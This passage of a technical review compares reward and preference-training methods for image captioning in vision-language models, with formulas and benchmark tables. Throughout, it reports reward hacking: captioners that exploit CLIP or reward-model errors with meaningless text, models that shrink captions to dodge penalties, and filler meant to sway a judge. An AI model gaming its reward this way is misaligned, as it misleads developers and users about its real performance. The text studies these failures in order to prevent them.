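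Re3Cap also uses a CLIP-type encoder. It retrieves images similar to the input and compares their descriptions with those retrieved using the model's own caption. The model uses the differences to revise its caption, keeping, removing or adding details, and then learns to produce the revised version from the image alone. Jia and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.64% over GRPO in describing relations on a set of 500 COCO images. This improvement doesn't show that the GRPO-trained model hacked its reward, because it may just have learned less from it.

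Both Cho and colleagues and Moratelli and colleagues found stronger evidence, because CLIPScore rose while their captioners' language broke down. But those captioners were small, and their training objectives didn't penalize drift. Jia and colleagues train larger vision-language models with a small drift penalty and include CLIP similarity among their GRPO rewards, but only for two passes over 6,500 images, or about 50 batches. Testing the objection properly would require continuing such a run for much longer and checking whether CLIP similarity keeps rising after the accuracy of objects, attributes and relations has started to fall.

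## Choosing preference pairs by image-text similarity

Researchers can also use CLIP just to sort captions into better and worse ones before training. The policy then learns from those pairs by DPO, with no further scoring unless the researchers repeat the cycle. CLIP-DPO builds its pairs once, while Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) rebuilds them over several rounds. Both methods made LLaVA-1.5 hallucinate far fewer objects, without the broken language that followed direct training on CLIPScore.

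### How CLIP-DPO builds its pairs

In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) first tested whether CLIP could correct the policy's mistakes. They took 1,000 detailed captions and had GPT-4 write three false versions of each, with an added object, a changed attribute or a changed relation. They kept only the false captions to which LLaVA-1.5 assigned a higher probability than the true ones, which left 61 with added objects, 76 with wrong attributes and 119 with wrong relations. CLIP ranked the true caption higher in 83% of the cases with added objects, but in only 59% of cases for its worst error type, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. CLIP can therefore supply information that the policy lacks, but mainly about which objects are present.

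The method has five steps:

1. **Generate.** Small vision-language models from the MobileVLM-v2 family each write five captions per image, one for each of five prompts. The images come from the 2.9 million in these models' own fine-tuning data. A language model also turns the captions into two questions per image, each with a right and a wrong answer.
2. **Rank.** A large CLIP model (ViT-H/14) computes the cosine similarity between each caption and its image.
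3. **Filter the captions.** Ouali and colleagues drop captions with a cosine below about 0.28, and also long captions, because CLIP learned mostly from short text. They thin out pictures of text too, which tend to get the highest scores.
4. **Choose the pairs.** Two captions of an image can form a pair if their cosines differ by more than about 0.02 and their lengths are similar. The pair with the widest difference goes into the training set.
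5. **Train.** The policy makes one pass over 750,000 pairs with DPO. About 50,000 of these are pairs of answers to questions, and the rest are pairs of captions.

Ouali and colleagues describe the captions as self-generated. That fits the MobileVLM-v2 models, but LLaVA-1.5 learned from captions that other models had written.

When the CLIP gap between two captions is wide, CLIP is more likely to have ranked them correctly, but the policy may have little to learn from an obvious mistake. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divided an existing set of preference pairs into quarters by CLIP gap and trained LLaVA-1.5 on each quarter separately. Before training, 54.7% of the model's captions contained a hallucinated object on Object HalBench, a test based on CHAIR. Training on the quarter with the narrowest gaps lowered this to 41.3%, while training on the quarter with the widest gaps lowered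 it only to 52.7%. These pairs already had labels from another source, but CLIP-DPO also uses the gap to decide which caption is better, so choosing narrow gaps there would produce more wrong labels.

### CLIP-DPO's results

Ouali and colleagues compared CLIP-DPO with HA-DPO, an earlier method that uses GPT-4 to build pairs of responses, one with hallucinations and one without. The table shows their results on AMBER, including the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated (CHAIR) and the share of responses that contain a hallucination (Hal).

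| Model | CHAIR (%) | Cover (%) | Hal (%) | AMBER Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 83.5 |
| with HA-DPO | 7.2 | 33.6 | 19.7 | 86.7 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 3.7 | 47.8 | 16.6 | 89.6 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 3.8 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 81.4 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 4.2 | 38.9 | 10.8 | 85.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 4.8 | 38.7 | 11.1 | 86.0 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 4.7 | 41.5 | 13.1 | 87.8 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 4.4 | 38.9 | 10.4 | 84.9 |
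| with CLIP-DPO | 4.0 | 38.0 | 10.1 | 88.3 |

For LLaVA-1.5, CLIP-DPO more than halved both hallucination rates and lowered coverage by about three points. HA-DPO also greatly reduced Hal, but coverage fell by 17 points and the hallucination rate per object barely changed, so its captions mostly mentioned fewer things.

The MobileVLM-v2 results are much weaker than their AMBER Scores suggest, because the gains in those scores come almost entirely from yes-or-no questions. In free descriptions, the two smaller models hallucinated in slightly more responses after training, and the largest hardly changed. These models already mentioned fewer objects and made fewer errors than LLaVA-1.5, which left less to correct.

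Other abilities changed little on average. LLaVA-1.5's mean score over six general benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 67.9, and its POPE score went from 85.9 to 85.8. The model got better at naming the main object in a picture. Ouali and colleagues asked it for a description and matched this to a list of category names, using SigLIP instead of the CLIP model that had ranked the pairs. Average accuracy over nine datasets rose from 40.0% to 47.4%, with a gain of almost 11 points on pet breeds. Captioners trained directly on a CLIP reward also used more specific names.

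CLIP-DPO can make a model worse if the scorer is poor enough. When the original CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked the pairs, the smallest MobileVLM-v2 model's AMBER Score fell from 81.4 before training to 79.8. With three other encoders, the score rose to between 84.3 and 85.3.

### Calibrated Self-Rewarding

*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (CSR; Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) builds on self-rewarding, in which a language model both writes the candidate answers and ranks them. A vision-language model that neglects the image when writing may also neglect it when ranking, so CSR corrects the model's own scores by combining them with a CLIP score.

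The policy writes its candidates sentence by sentence. At each step it proposes several next sentences, and every one gets a score. The search keeps some of the highest-scoring sentences and some of the lowest-scoring, then continues from both until the responses are complete. Keeping the low scorers provides bad examples in the policy's own style. Each sentence s gets two scores:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{t} P(s_t \mid I, x, s_{<t}) \qquad R_I(s) = \max\left(100 \cos(I, s),\, 0\right)$$

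$R_T$ is the probability that the policy gives the sentence, computed by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. $R_I$ is the CLIP similarity between the sentence and the image. The reward is a weighted sum of the two,

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1 - \lambda) R_T(s)$$

and a response's reward is the sum over its sentences. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which favours the image score. They also limited each newly written piece to 74 tokens so that it would fit into CLIP's text encoder.

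For each image, the responses with the highest and lowest totals become the winner and loser of the preference pair. After each round of DPO, the trained policy generates new responses to the same roughly 13,000 images and prompts, and it also serves as the reference model for the next round. Three rounds took about 3.5 hours on one GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model.

In an example pair with invented numbers, both responses describe the photograph of the dog on the sofa. They both begin with "A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa", which scores 27.005 (a cosine of 0.30 and a probability of 0.05), and differ only in the second sentence.

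| Second sentence | Policy's probability | Cosine | Reward for the sentence | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat lies beside it. | 0.020 | 0.22 | 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 0.020 = 19.802 | 46.807 |
| A laptop lies beside it. | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 0.008 = 22.501 | 49.506 |

The policy gives the cat 2.5 times the probability of the laptop, so ranking by the policy's probabilities would make the false caption the winner. The image score reverses this ranking, and DPO then makes the laptop more probable relative to the cat. If CLIP had wrongly given the cat a cosine of 0.26, the false caption would still have won.

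The example also shows a mismatch between the published formula and the reported rewards. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the policy's probability adds at most 0.1 to a sentence's reward, enough to outweigh a difference in cosine of only about 0.001 or less. Zhou and colleagues report average rewards of around 0.5, far too low for this scale, so their software probably rescales the scores before combining them.

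### Gains by round and without the image score

Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 for up to five rounds. The average in the table covers twelve measures, converted so that higher is better. CHAIR_s is computed over whole captions on 500 COCO images.

| Rounds | Average, 7B | CHAIR_s, 7B | Caption length, 7B | CHAIR_s, 13B | Caption length, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.61 | 48.8 | 89.0 | 48.3 | 89.7 |
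| 1 | 71.02 | 26.6 | 80.6 | 36.0 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 71.74 | 23.0 | 82.6 | 36.0 | 105.0 |
| 3 | 72.09 | 21.0 | 83.3 | 28.0 | 107.8 |
| 4 | 72.24 | 19.0 | 81.3 | 27.4 | 112.3 |
| 5 | 72.39 | 18.3 | 82.1 | 28.0 | 102.4 |

The first round produced nearly three quarters of the smaller model's improvement in CHAIR_s. The larger model improved while its captions became longer, so brevity doesn't explain its result. The smaller model's captions became about 8% shorter, which may explain a little of its improvement. Zhou and colleagues did not measure coverage.

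Removing the image score and ranking responses by the policy's probability alone lowered the 7B model's average from 72.39 to 68.46. The 13B model's average fell from 71.95 to 68.12, barely above its 68.08 before training. Using only the image score was also much worse than using both, with averages of 67.49 for the 7B model and 69.23 for the 13B. The 7B comparison may favour the full method, because 72.39 is its average after five rounds and the other versions may have had fewer. But the full method had already reached 72.09 after three rounds, so the difference would still be large.

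These averages mix hallucination with general ability, but a separate test of λ shows the effect on hallucination more directly. After three rounds, CHAIR_s for the 7B model was 40.8% with λ at 0.1, 28.2% at 0.5 and 21.0% at 0.9.

Most of the gain may not require CLIP. Zhou and colleagues also ran ordinary self-rewarding, in which LLaVA-1.5 judges which of two of its own responses is better. Without any CLIP score, CHAIR_s for the 7B model fell to 24.0%, against 21.0% for CSR. On 500 captions, chance could easily produce a difference of three points. CSR's advantage on the 13B model is more convincing (28.0% against 37.0%).

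An independent check of CSR's POPE results was less favourable. Zhou and colleagues report that POPE accuracy for the 7B model rose from 85.90% to 87.01%. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the publicly released CSR weights in *RE-ALIGN*, and the 7B model scored slightly lower than the original on all three versions of POPE, for example 87.83 against 88.14 on the random version. The 13B model gained 0.3 to 0.4 points on two versions and lost 0.1 on the third. Xing and colleagues did not repeat the CHAIR test, so their results neither support nor contradict CSR's largest reported gain. A model can also improve its descriptions without getting better at POPE's yes-or-no questions, as LLaVA-1.5 did with CLIP-DPO.

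### Do fixed pairs limit reward hacking?

A common explanation for the absence of collapse is that fixed pairs stop the policy from searching for the scorer's errors. A captioner trained directly on CLIPScore can produce a meaningless ending that raises the score, learn to produce it more often, and then find one that scores even higher. With fixed pairs, such an ending can be preferred only if it already appears in a candidate caption. CLIP-DPO's candidates come from ordinary captioning models, which presumably write few such endings, and its filters remove some of the captions that CLIP might score incorrectly.

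This protects against scorer errors that only a search would uncover, but not against errors on ordinary captions, which carry over directly into the preference pairs. Such errors probably explain why the MobileVLM-v2 model got worse when the original CLIP ranked its pairs.

With enough training, DPO can also make a feature that is slightly more common among the winners far more common in the policy's output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in language models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Fixed pairs therefore don't fully prevent over-optimisation, at least in text-only models.

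CSR is a partial test because its policy writes new candidates every round and so gets new chances to exploit CLIP, but there is little sign that it did. The winners' average reward rose from 0.4885 to 0.5040 after the first round of training, but only to 0.5066 over the next three, while the benchmark average kept rising slightly. However, Zhou and colleagues stopped after five rounds and used the same images throughout. The reward also included the policy's own probability, which should penalize strange text.

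Other differences could explain the contrast with direct training just as well. DPO compares the policy with a reference model throughout training, whereas the captioners that collapsed were trained without a penalty for drift. CLIP-DPO also used a low learning rate, as did DiscriTune, which stayed fluent despite training directly on a CLIP-based reward.

Using comparisons instead of raw scores may also matter. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) studied image generators that kept producing new outputs during training. When the reward was the raw score from HPSv2, a human-preference scorer, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160. Rewarding each image by how often it won comparisons with the others in its group prevented the collapse. A variant that derived the wins from ordinary scores was also more stable, which suggests that the comparisons themselves helped. If the same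 holds for captions, part of DPO's apparent safety comes from ignoring the size of the score difference, and a method without a fixed set of pairs could have the same benefit.

The claim that training on fixed pairs is safer is plausible but unproven. No published experiment appears to train the same captioning model both offline, on fixed pairs, and online, with new captions scored throughout training, using the same similarity scorer. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) comes closest, comparing DPO and GRPO under the same set of reward models, but it studies image generation. A proper test for captions would use the same images, starting model and CLIP encoder for both methods, and track fluency, hallucination and coverage during training. It would also need several amounts of training for each method, since Gao and colleagues found that the curve of true reward depends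 on the optimisation method.

### Later methods and newer models

Ouali et al. and Zhou et al. tested only LLaVA-1.5, MobileVLM-v2 and Vila, which are now old models. The benefit varied even among these models. Three rounds of CSR lowered CHAIR_s from 31.0% to 28.0% on Vila, a much smaller fall than on LLaVA-1.5. Later work covers newer models but has mostly stopped using image-text similarity to decide which caption is better.

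Xing and colleagues use similarity between images instead. In their method, Re-Align, GPT-4o mini writes the preferred response and then blanks out the parts about objects, attributes and relations. CLIP's image encoder finds similar pictures in the training set, and a vision-language model fills in the blanks based on one of them. For the dog photograph, the most similar picture might show a dog on a red sofa beside a cat, so the completed text would mention a red sofa and a cat. If the completed text has a text similarity of 0.95 or more to the preferred response, the method tries the next picture. Otherwise, the completed text becomes the rejected response.

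Training then adds a second term to the DPO loss. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response, I the correct image and I′ the retrieved one:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I', x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I', x)}\right)$$

This term trains the policy to assign the correct description a higher probability given the right image than given the similar one. A policy that ignored the image would assign the same probability in both cases. The two probabilities would cancel and the term would depend only on the reference model, so the policy could not reduce it.

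On the random version of POPE, Re-Align raised LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B from 88.83 to 90.55 and the newer Janus-Pro-7B from 88.41 to 89.73. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs raised LLaVA-1.6-Mistral to only 88.93, so most of its gain came from the added term. On the adversarial version, both models gained about 0.6 points. POPE's label errors make such small gains hard to interpret. Xing and colleagues did not measure hallucination in free-form descriptions with CHAIR or AMBER.

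In DA-DPO, Qiu and colleagues use CLIP only to help weight pairs that already have labels. They estimate how easy each pair is from the CLIP gap and a gap in LLaVA's own probabilities. Easy pairs get a larger β, up to twice the usual value, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point on those pairs. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, ordinary DPO on these pairs gave a Hal rate of 35.7% on AMBER. Weighting by CLIP alone lowered it to 31.9%, and weighting by both gaps lowered it to 28.0%, with coverage only one point below that of ordinary DPO.

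On the newer LLaVA-OneVision 7B, DA-DPO cut Hal from 70.4% to 51.8%, but coverage fell from 74.8% to 64.1%. On Object HalBench, the share of captions with a hallucination dropped from 41.3% to 28.0%, while the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated stayed at about 8%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from captions that mention fewer objects.

Longer captions are another reason to replace CLIP, which ignores text past a fixed length. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of 22,000 pairs the deliberate error came after that limit, so both captions got the same score. The paper also tried using CLIP to filter the good examples for training a reward model. Training on the quarter with the highest CLIP scores gave an accuracy of 0.685 on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the 0.698 from a random quarter.

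*VaPR* (2025) applies DPO to Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL using pairs in which a language model inserts specific errors while keeping style and length similar. The similarity matters because the rejected response in earlier collections sometimes differed so much in style that the policy could recognise it without the image. *HII-DPO* (2026) returns to the policy's own outputs and rejects a response if an object detector can't find something it mentions. It then selects pairs that are identical except for one sentence, which is accurate in one version and contains a hallucinated object in the other, so that DPO acts only on the error.

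## Rewards that check a caption claim by claim

A claim-by-claim reward can show which part of a caption is wrong, unlike a similarity score. In several experiments, such rewards sharply reduced hallucination or let captions mention more without raising the error rate. Results depend on whether the reward also accounts for omissions and on which words it rewards or penalizes.

### Scoring one caption

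Suppose the sleeping dog wears a red collar, and the policy writes, "A brown dog with a red collar sleeps on a blue sofa next to a cat. A laptop lies on the floor." A person has listed ten facts about the photograph: there is a dog, it is brown, it is asleep, it is on a sofa, the sofa is blue, there is a laptop, the laptop is open, it is beside the dog, there is a window, and the window is behind the sofa.

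| Claim in the caption | True? | On the person's list? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | Yes | Yes |
| The dog is brown | Yes | Yes |
| The dog has a red collar | Yes | No |
| The dog is asleep | Yes | Yes |
| The dog is on a sofa | Yes | Yes |
| The sofa is blue | Yes | Yes |
| A cat is next to the dog | No | No |
| There is a laptop | Yes | Yes |
| The laptop is on the floor | No | No |

Seven of the nine claims are true, so precision is 78%. Coverage is harder to compute because no list of facts about a picture is complete. The caption includes six of the ten listed facts, but a score of 6/10 would give it no credit for the collar, which isn't on the list.

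Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, handle this with a measure called DCScore. Let P be the caption's claims, T the true ones among them, O the facts on the person's list, and Q the claims that match the list:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T|}{|P|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|Q| + |T \setminus Q|}{|O| + |T \setminus Q|}$$

The term $|T \setminus Q|$ counts true claims that the list lacks. The collar adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, so coverage is 7/11, or 64%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, is 0.70. The caption "A dog" would have 100% precision but 10% coverage, for an F1 of only 0.18. DCScore averages two such F1 scores, one for all claims and one for only the claims that directly describe the image.

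Ye and colleagues compared DCScore with human ratings of 500 detailed captions. DCScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the next best measure and 0.22 for CLIPScore. The paper lists the number of raters only as "X", apparently an unfilled placeholder, so it's hard to judge how reliable the ratings were.

### People as the first checkers

RLHF-V, published in 2024, used human annotators to correct the wrong segments of a model's responses. The corrections show exactly where each error is, but they take a lot of labour. Reward models trained on them may also generalise poorly. When Ye and colleagues trained a reward model on RLHF-V's data, it correctly ranked 94.7% of held-out pairs from the same collection, but its accuracy on five other collections ranged from 30.7% to 82.0%. Some of this drop may arise because the collections differ in how their makers chose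 the better response.

LLaVA-RLHF, from Sun and colleagues, asked people only to compare whole responses. Annotators picked the response with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. Collecting 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000. In early runs, the reward model trained on these comparisons sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations, so the policy could exploit it. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model text known to be true, such as the five human-written captions that come with each COCO image. A reward model that has trouble detecting whether an image contains a cat can still detect that a response contradicts the captions.

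They added a penalty for wrong answers to questions with a known answer, and another for length because longer responses tended to contain more hallucinations. On LLaVA-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 86.3 after ordinary fine-tuning to 94.1. The length penalty has a drawback for captions, since it also penalizes every additional true detail.

### Vision-language models as checkers

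RLAIF-V replaced the annotators with open models that judge whether the claims in a response are correct. FeedQuill, from Ye and colleagues, also uses open models, and adds a reward for saying more:

1. Several responses to the same image provide the raw material.
2. A language model splits each response into claims and rewrites them so that they make sense alone. "It is open" becomes "The laptop is open."
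3. Several open vision-language models answer whether each claim is correct, and FeedQuill combines their answers.
4. FeedQuill builds two sets of preference pairs. In one, the better response has the higher share of true claims. In the other, it has more claims, true or not.
5. Each set trains its own reward model, and reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the two rewards.

Ye and colleagues tested the two rewards separately. The table shows DCScore on their benchmark, DeCapBench, which has 400 images with very detailed, human-checked descriptions.

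| Reward | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.50 | 25.55 |
| Share of true claims only | 25.21 | 26.23 |
| Number of claims only | 10.03 | 15.11 |
| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 |

Rewarding only the number of claims made results much worse, as expected, since that reward counts claims whether or not they are true. Rewarding only the share of claims that were true caused no visible harm but helped little. Nearly all the improvement depended on using both rewards together.

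The same LLaVA-1.5 7B model also trained on preference data from earlier methods.

| Preference data | CHAIR_s (%) | DCScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 24.50 |
| HA-DPO | 49.3 | 22.45 |
| CSR | 15.7 | 23.70 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.5 | 28.21 |
| FeedQuill | 5.1 | 34.52 |

CSR, which ranks responses mainly by CLIP similarity, reduced hallucinated objects by two thirds without improving DCScore. The two methods that check claims improved both measures. FeedQuill also raised the average score on mmHal-V from 1.85 to 2.60. Ye and colleagues describe this 40.5% rise as a reduction in hallucinations, but it doesn't measure how much the number of hallucinations fell.

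Much of FeedQuill's benefit seems to come from other models' captions. When the 13B model's preference pairs contained only its own responses, DCScore reached 26.32, barely above the untrained model's 25.55. Pairs from other LLaVA models' responses gave 34.84. The reward model may need training on more detailed captions before it can reward them.

CCCaption, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, checks claims during training. Its correctness reward splits each new caption into at most five claims, and a judge model scores each from 0 to 1. Its completeness reward asks how many questions about the image another model can answer from the caption. The total is

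$$R = \alpha R_{\text{complete}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{correct}}$$

with α set to 0.05. By this formula, correctness gets 95% of the weight. However, Tang and colleagues explain the low value by saying that hallucinations are sparse, which would make more sense if α applied to correctness.

They trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with each reward alone. In the table, "answered" is the percentage of questions a model could answer from the captions, and "faithful" is the score for claims judged free of hallucination.

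| Reward | ChartQA: answered | ChartQA: faithful | OCRBench: answered | OCRBench: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the correctness reward alone lowered the share of answered questions by almost 10 points. This fits the prediction that a precision reward favours captions with fewer claims, though there was no such drop on ChartQA. Averaged over nine datasets, the full method raised faithfulness only from 70.19 to 70.57. The gain may be small because the correctness judge is Qwen3-VL-2B, the model the policy started from, so it probably misses many of the policy's mistakes.

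### A second caption as a guide to what to check

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a second caption of the same image to compare with the policy's. A judge that sees only the image and a long caption has to work out for itself what might be wrong or missing. If the second caption mentions a window and the policy's caption doesn't, the judge checks the image for one. If the two captions disagree about where the laptop is, the judge goes by the image, so an error in the second caption shouldn't count against the policy.

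VCap doesn't count claims. In a single pass the judge lists the problems it has found and gives three scores from 0 to 10:

$$R = 0.05\, s_{\text{correct}} + 0.04\, s_{\text{complete}} + 0.01\, s_{\text{text}}$$

The last score rewards fluent, concise writing and penalizes remarks such as "no detail is omitted", which the policy might otherwise use to get a higher score from the judge.

Lu and colleagues argue that a weak second caption can still train a strong captioner. They imagine an image with N facts, of which the second caption mentions m at random. If the policy's caption contains c true facts, the chance that it includes all m is

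$$P_{\text{complete}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i}$$

and if it contains e false ones, the chance that none of them falls on a point that the second caption mentions is

$$P_{\text{correct}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

With 20 facts and a second caption that mentions 5, increasing c from 10 to 15 raises the first probability from 1.6% to 19%. One error goes undetected 75% of the time, and two errors both go undetected 55% of the time. The best caption therefore includes every fact and has no errors, whatever the value of m, and a better second caption strengthens this incentive.

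The argument depends on the second caption mentioning facts at random, but real captions favour prominent objects. In the first round, the second captions came from the untrained policy, which probably leaves out the same minor details every time. In addition, the actual reward uses the judge's scores instead of these probabilities.

Even so, the results are good. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 29,000 images, then used the trained model to write better second captions and trained the original model again. On CapMAS, a benchmark that uses model judges to score factuality and coverage, factuality rose from 76.25 to 81.48 after the first round and 86.42 after the second, while coverage rose from 71.30 to 73.95 and then 74.18. Lu and colleagues say the second round improved every metric, but precision on DeCapBench fell from 87.80 to 86.42.

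When they removed the second caption from the judge's input, the CapMAS average was 77.65, no better than the untrained model's 77.91. When they removed the image instead, the average was 81.04, surprisingly close to the 81.52 with the full input. Most of the first round's gain therefore came from comparing the two captions. True details may recur across captions more often than invented ones, so disagreement between captions would often point to an error. But if a model always adds a nonexistent keyboard beside a laptop, both captions will mention it, and the judge can catch the mistake only by checking the image.

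Human annotators also evaluated VCap on 500 images. They confirmed 4,137 omissions in its captions, the fewest of five models, and 494 errors, the second fewest. But VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 351 to 497 for the other models, and few users would want that much text about one picture. The length fits the prediction that rewarding coverage favours long captions. The search for errors relied on comparing each caption with the other models' captions, so details that only VCap mentioned may have received less scrutiny.

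The reward ranked pairs of captions the same way people did 61.1% of the time. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but they count ties as agreement, which makes 61.1% look better than it is.

### Labels made in advance and credit for each part of a sentence

All these methods check individual claims but give the policy one reward for the whole caption. Long, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Beyond Saying Less* that this can teach a model to avoid errors by saying less. They changed both the labels and how training assigns credit.

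COCO labels cover only 80 object categories, so a reward based on them can't credit a caption for correctly mentioning any other object. Long and colleagues built a larger set of labels, called DOPA, for 5,000 COCO images. They collected the objects that the model being trained tended to mention, reduced them to 160 categories, and mapped 894 words and phrases to those categories. Another vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then judged whether each category was present in each image. This produced 800,000 yes-or-no labels, with about 11 categories present per image on average. During training, a program checks the objects in each caption against these labels, without a judge model. Before training, the model's captions mentioned an average of 5.13 objects that DOPA could check, compared with 2.73 for COCO's labels.

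The training method, SCAPO, splits each caption into parts of sentences, roughly clauses, and rewards each part separately. For part j of caption i, the reward is

$$r_{i,j} = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda_h(n^{\text{hal}}) & \text{if } n^{\text{hal}} > 0 \\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if the part names no listed object} \\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n^{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n^{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

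- $n^{\text{hal}}$ is the number of listed objects in the part that are absent from the image. If there is even one, the first line applies, so true objects in the same part can't make up for it.
- $n^{\text{new}}$ is the number of objects that are present and that the caption has not correctly named before.
- $n^{\text{rep}}$ is the number of objects that are present but that an earlier part has already named.
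- $r_h$, $r_g$ and $r_{\text{rep}}$ set the sizes of the penalty for hallucination, the reward for new objects and the reward for repeated ones. Long and colleagues use 1, 1 and 0.
- $r_{\text{reg}}$, set to 0.1, is a small penalty meant to discourage vague filler.
- $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_g$ control how the reward grows with the number of objects. Both are min(n, 1), so three objects count the same as one.

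With these settings, the reward for a part can only be +1, 0, −0.1 or −1. The table shows the rewards for a caption of the dog photograph, assuming all four objects are on the list.

| Part of the caption | Listed objects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa, | dog and sofa, both new | +1 |
| a cat lies next to it, | cat, absent | −1 |
| a laptop sits on the floor, | laptop, new | +1 |
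| and the mood is peaceful. | none | −0.1 |

Every token in a part gets that part's reward as its advantage. GRPO would instead give every token in the caption the same advantage. If the error about the cat lowered the caption's reward below its group's average, GRPO would also make the correct mentions of the dog and the laptop less probable. A short caption with no errors would get a higher reward, so the policy would learn to write more captions like it.

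Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SCAPO, GRPO and two variants of GRPO, all using the DOPA labels. They judged the results by the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that appear in the image.

| Method | AMBER | COCO, original labels | COCO, DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
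| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 47.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

With the same labels, ordinary GRPO lowered the AMBER score from 76.5 to 69.9, while SCAPO raised it to 82.8. Unless GRPO's hallucination rate rose, a score of 69.9 implies that its coverage fell from 64.0% to about 54% or 55%. A separate count of facts in detailed descriptions supports the explanation that coverage fell. The average dropped from 41.63 to 31.65 with GRPO and to 24.31 with DAPO, but stayed close to the original level with SCAPO.

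SCAPO's own gain on AMBER is almost entirely in coverage, which rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the hallucination rate only fell from 4.9% to 4.8%. Because the captions mention more objects at nearly the same error rate, they contain about 12% more hallucinated objects and 14% more real ones. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a difference of only six answers.

Long and colleagues also varied how they assigned credit. A whole-caption reward based only on the hallucination rate cut that rate to 4% but sharply reduced coverage. A whole-caption reward based on the combined score raised coverage, but the hallucination rate climbed to 17%. Whether whole-caption credit shortens captions therefore depends on the reward. Giving credit to each object separately made training unstable, and both hallucination and coverage rose.

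SCAPO also improved accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 83.9% to 87.4%, but the trained model first wrote a description and used it to answer. The untrained model reached 86.9% when it did the same, so training accounts for only half a percentage point of the gain. On the newer Qwen3-VL, SCAPO raised the combined AMBER score by less, from 76.0 to 78.8.

### Checkers make mistakes, and checking costs money

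Checking single claims is easier than judging a whole caption, but errors on those claims can still lead to captions being ranked wrongly. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One caption has nine true claims and one false, and another has eight true and two false. On average, the checker will accept 83% of the first caption's claims and 76% of the second's, but chance shifts each figure by about 10 points. It will rank the first caption higher only about 69% of the time, counting a tie as half right.

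Random errors like these slow training but average out over a long run, unlike consistent errors. If the checker always accepts the claim that there is a keyboard beside a laptop, even when there isn't one, the policy learns to mention keyboards. DCScore's formula would reward this twice, because a wrongly accepted claim raises both precision and coverage. Combining several models, as FeedQuill does, helps only when the models make different mistakes.

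Fixed labels can be wrong too. Long and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions for ambiguous objects, explaining, for example, how to distinguish a chair from a bench. They then checked 30 random images by hand for each label, and repeated this until they found no errors. This is a weak test for rare objects, and nearly half of the labels apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images. If an object was in 50 images and the judge missed it in 25, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of those mistakes only about 14% of the time. If those mistakes went unnoticed, the policy would lose a full point whenever it correctly named the object in those 25 images.

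The amount of checking needed depends on when it takes place. SCAPO's training run produced 320,000 captions with about five listed objects each, so checking them live would have taken around 1.6 million judgements. DOPA needed about half as many, plus some repeats, and other researchers can reuse its labels. But a new kind of image, such as medical scans, would need a new list and new labels. CCCaption checks captions live. With 44,000 images, five captions per image and 20 passes through the data, it needs up to 22 million claim checks, which may be why its judge is so small. FeedQuill runs its checks once, when it builds the preference pairs, but its reward models may score new kinds of captions wrongly.

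### Relations, colours and mood

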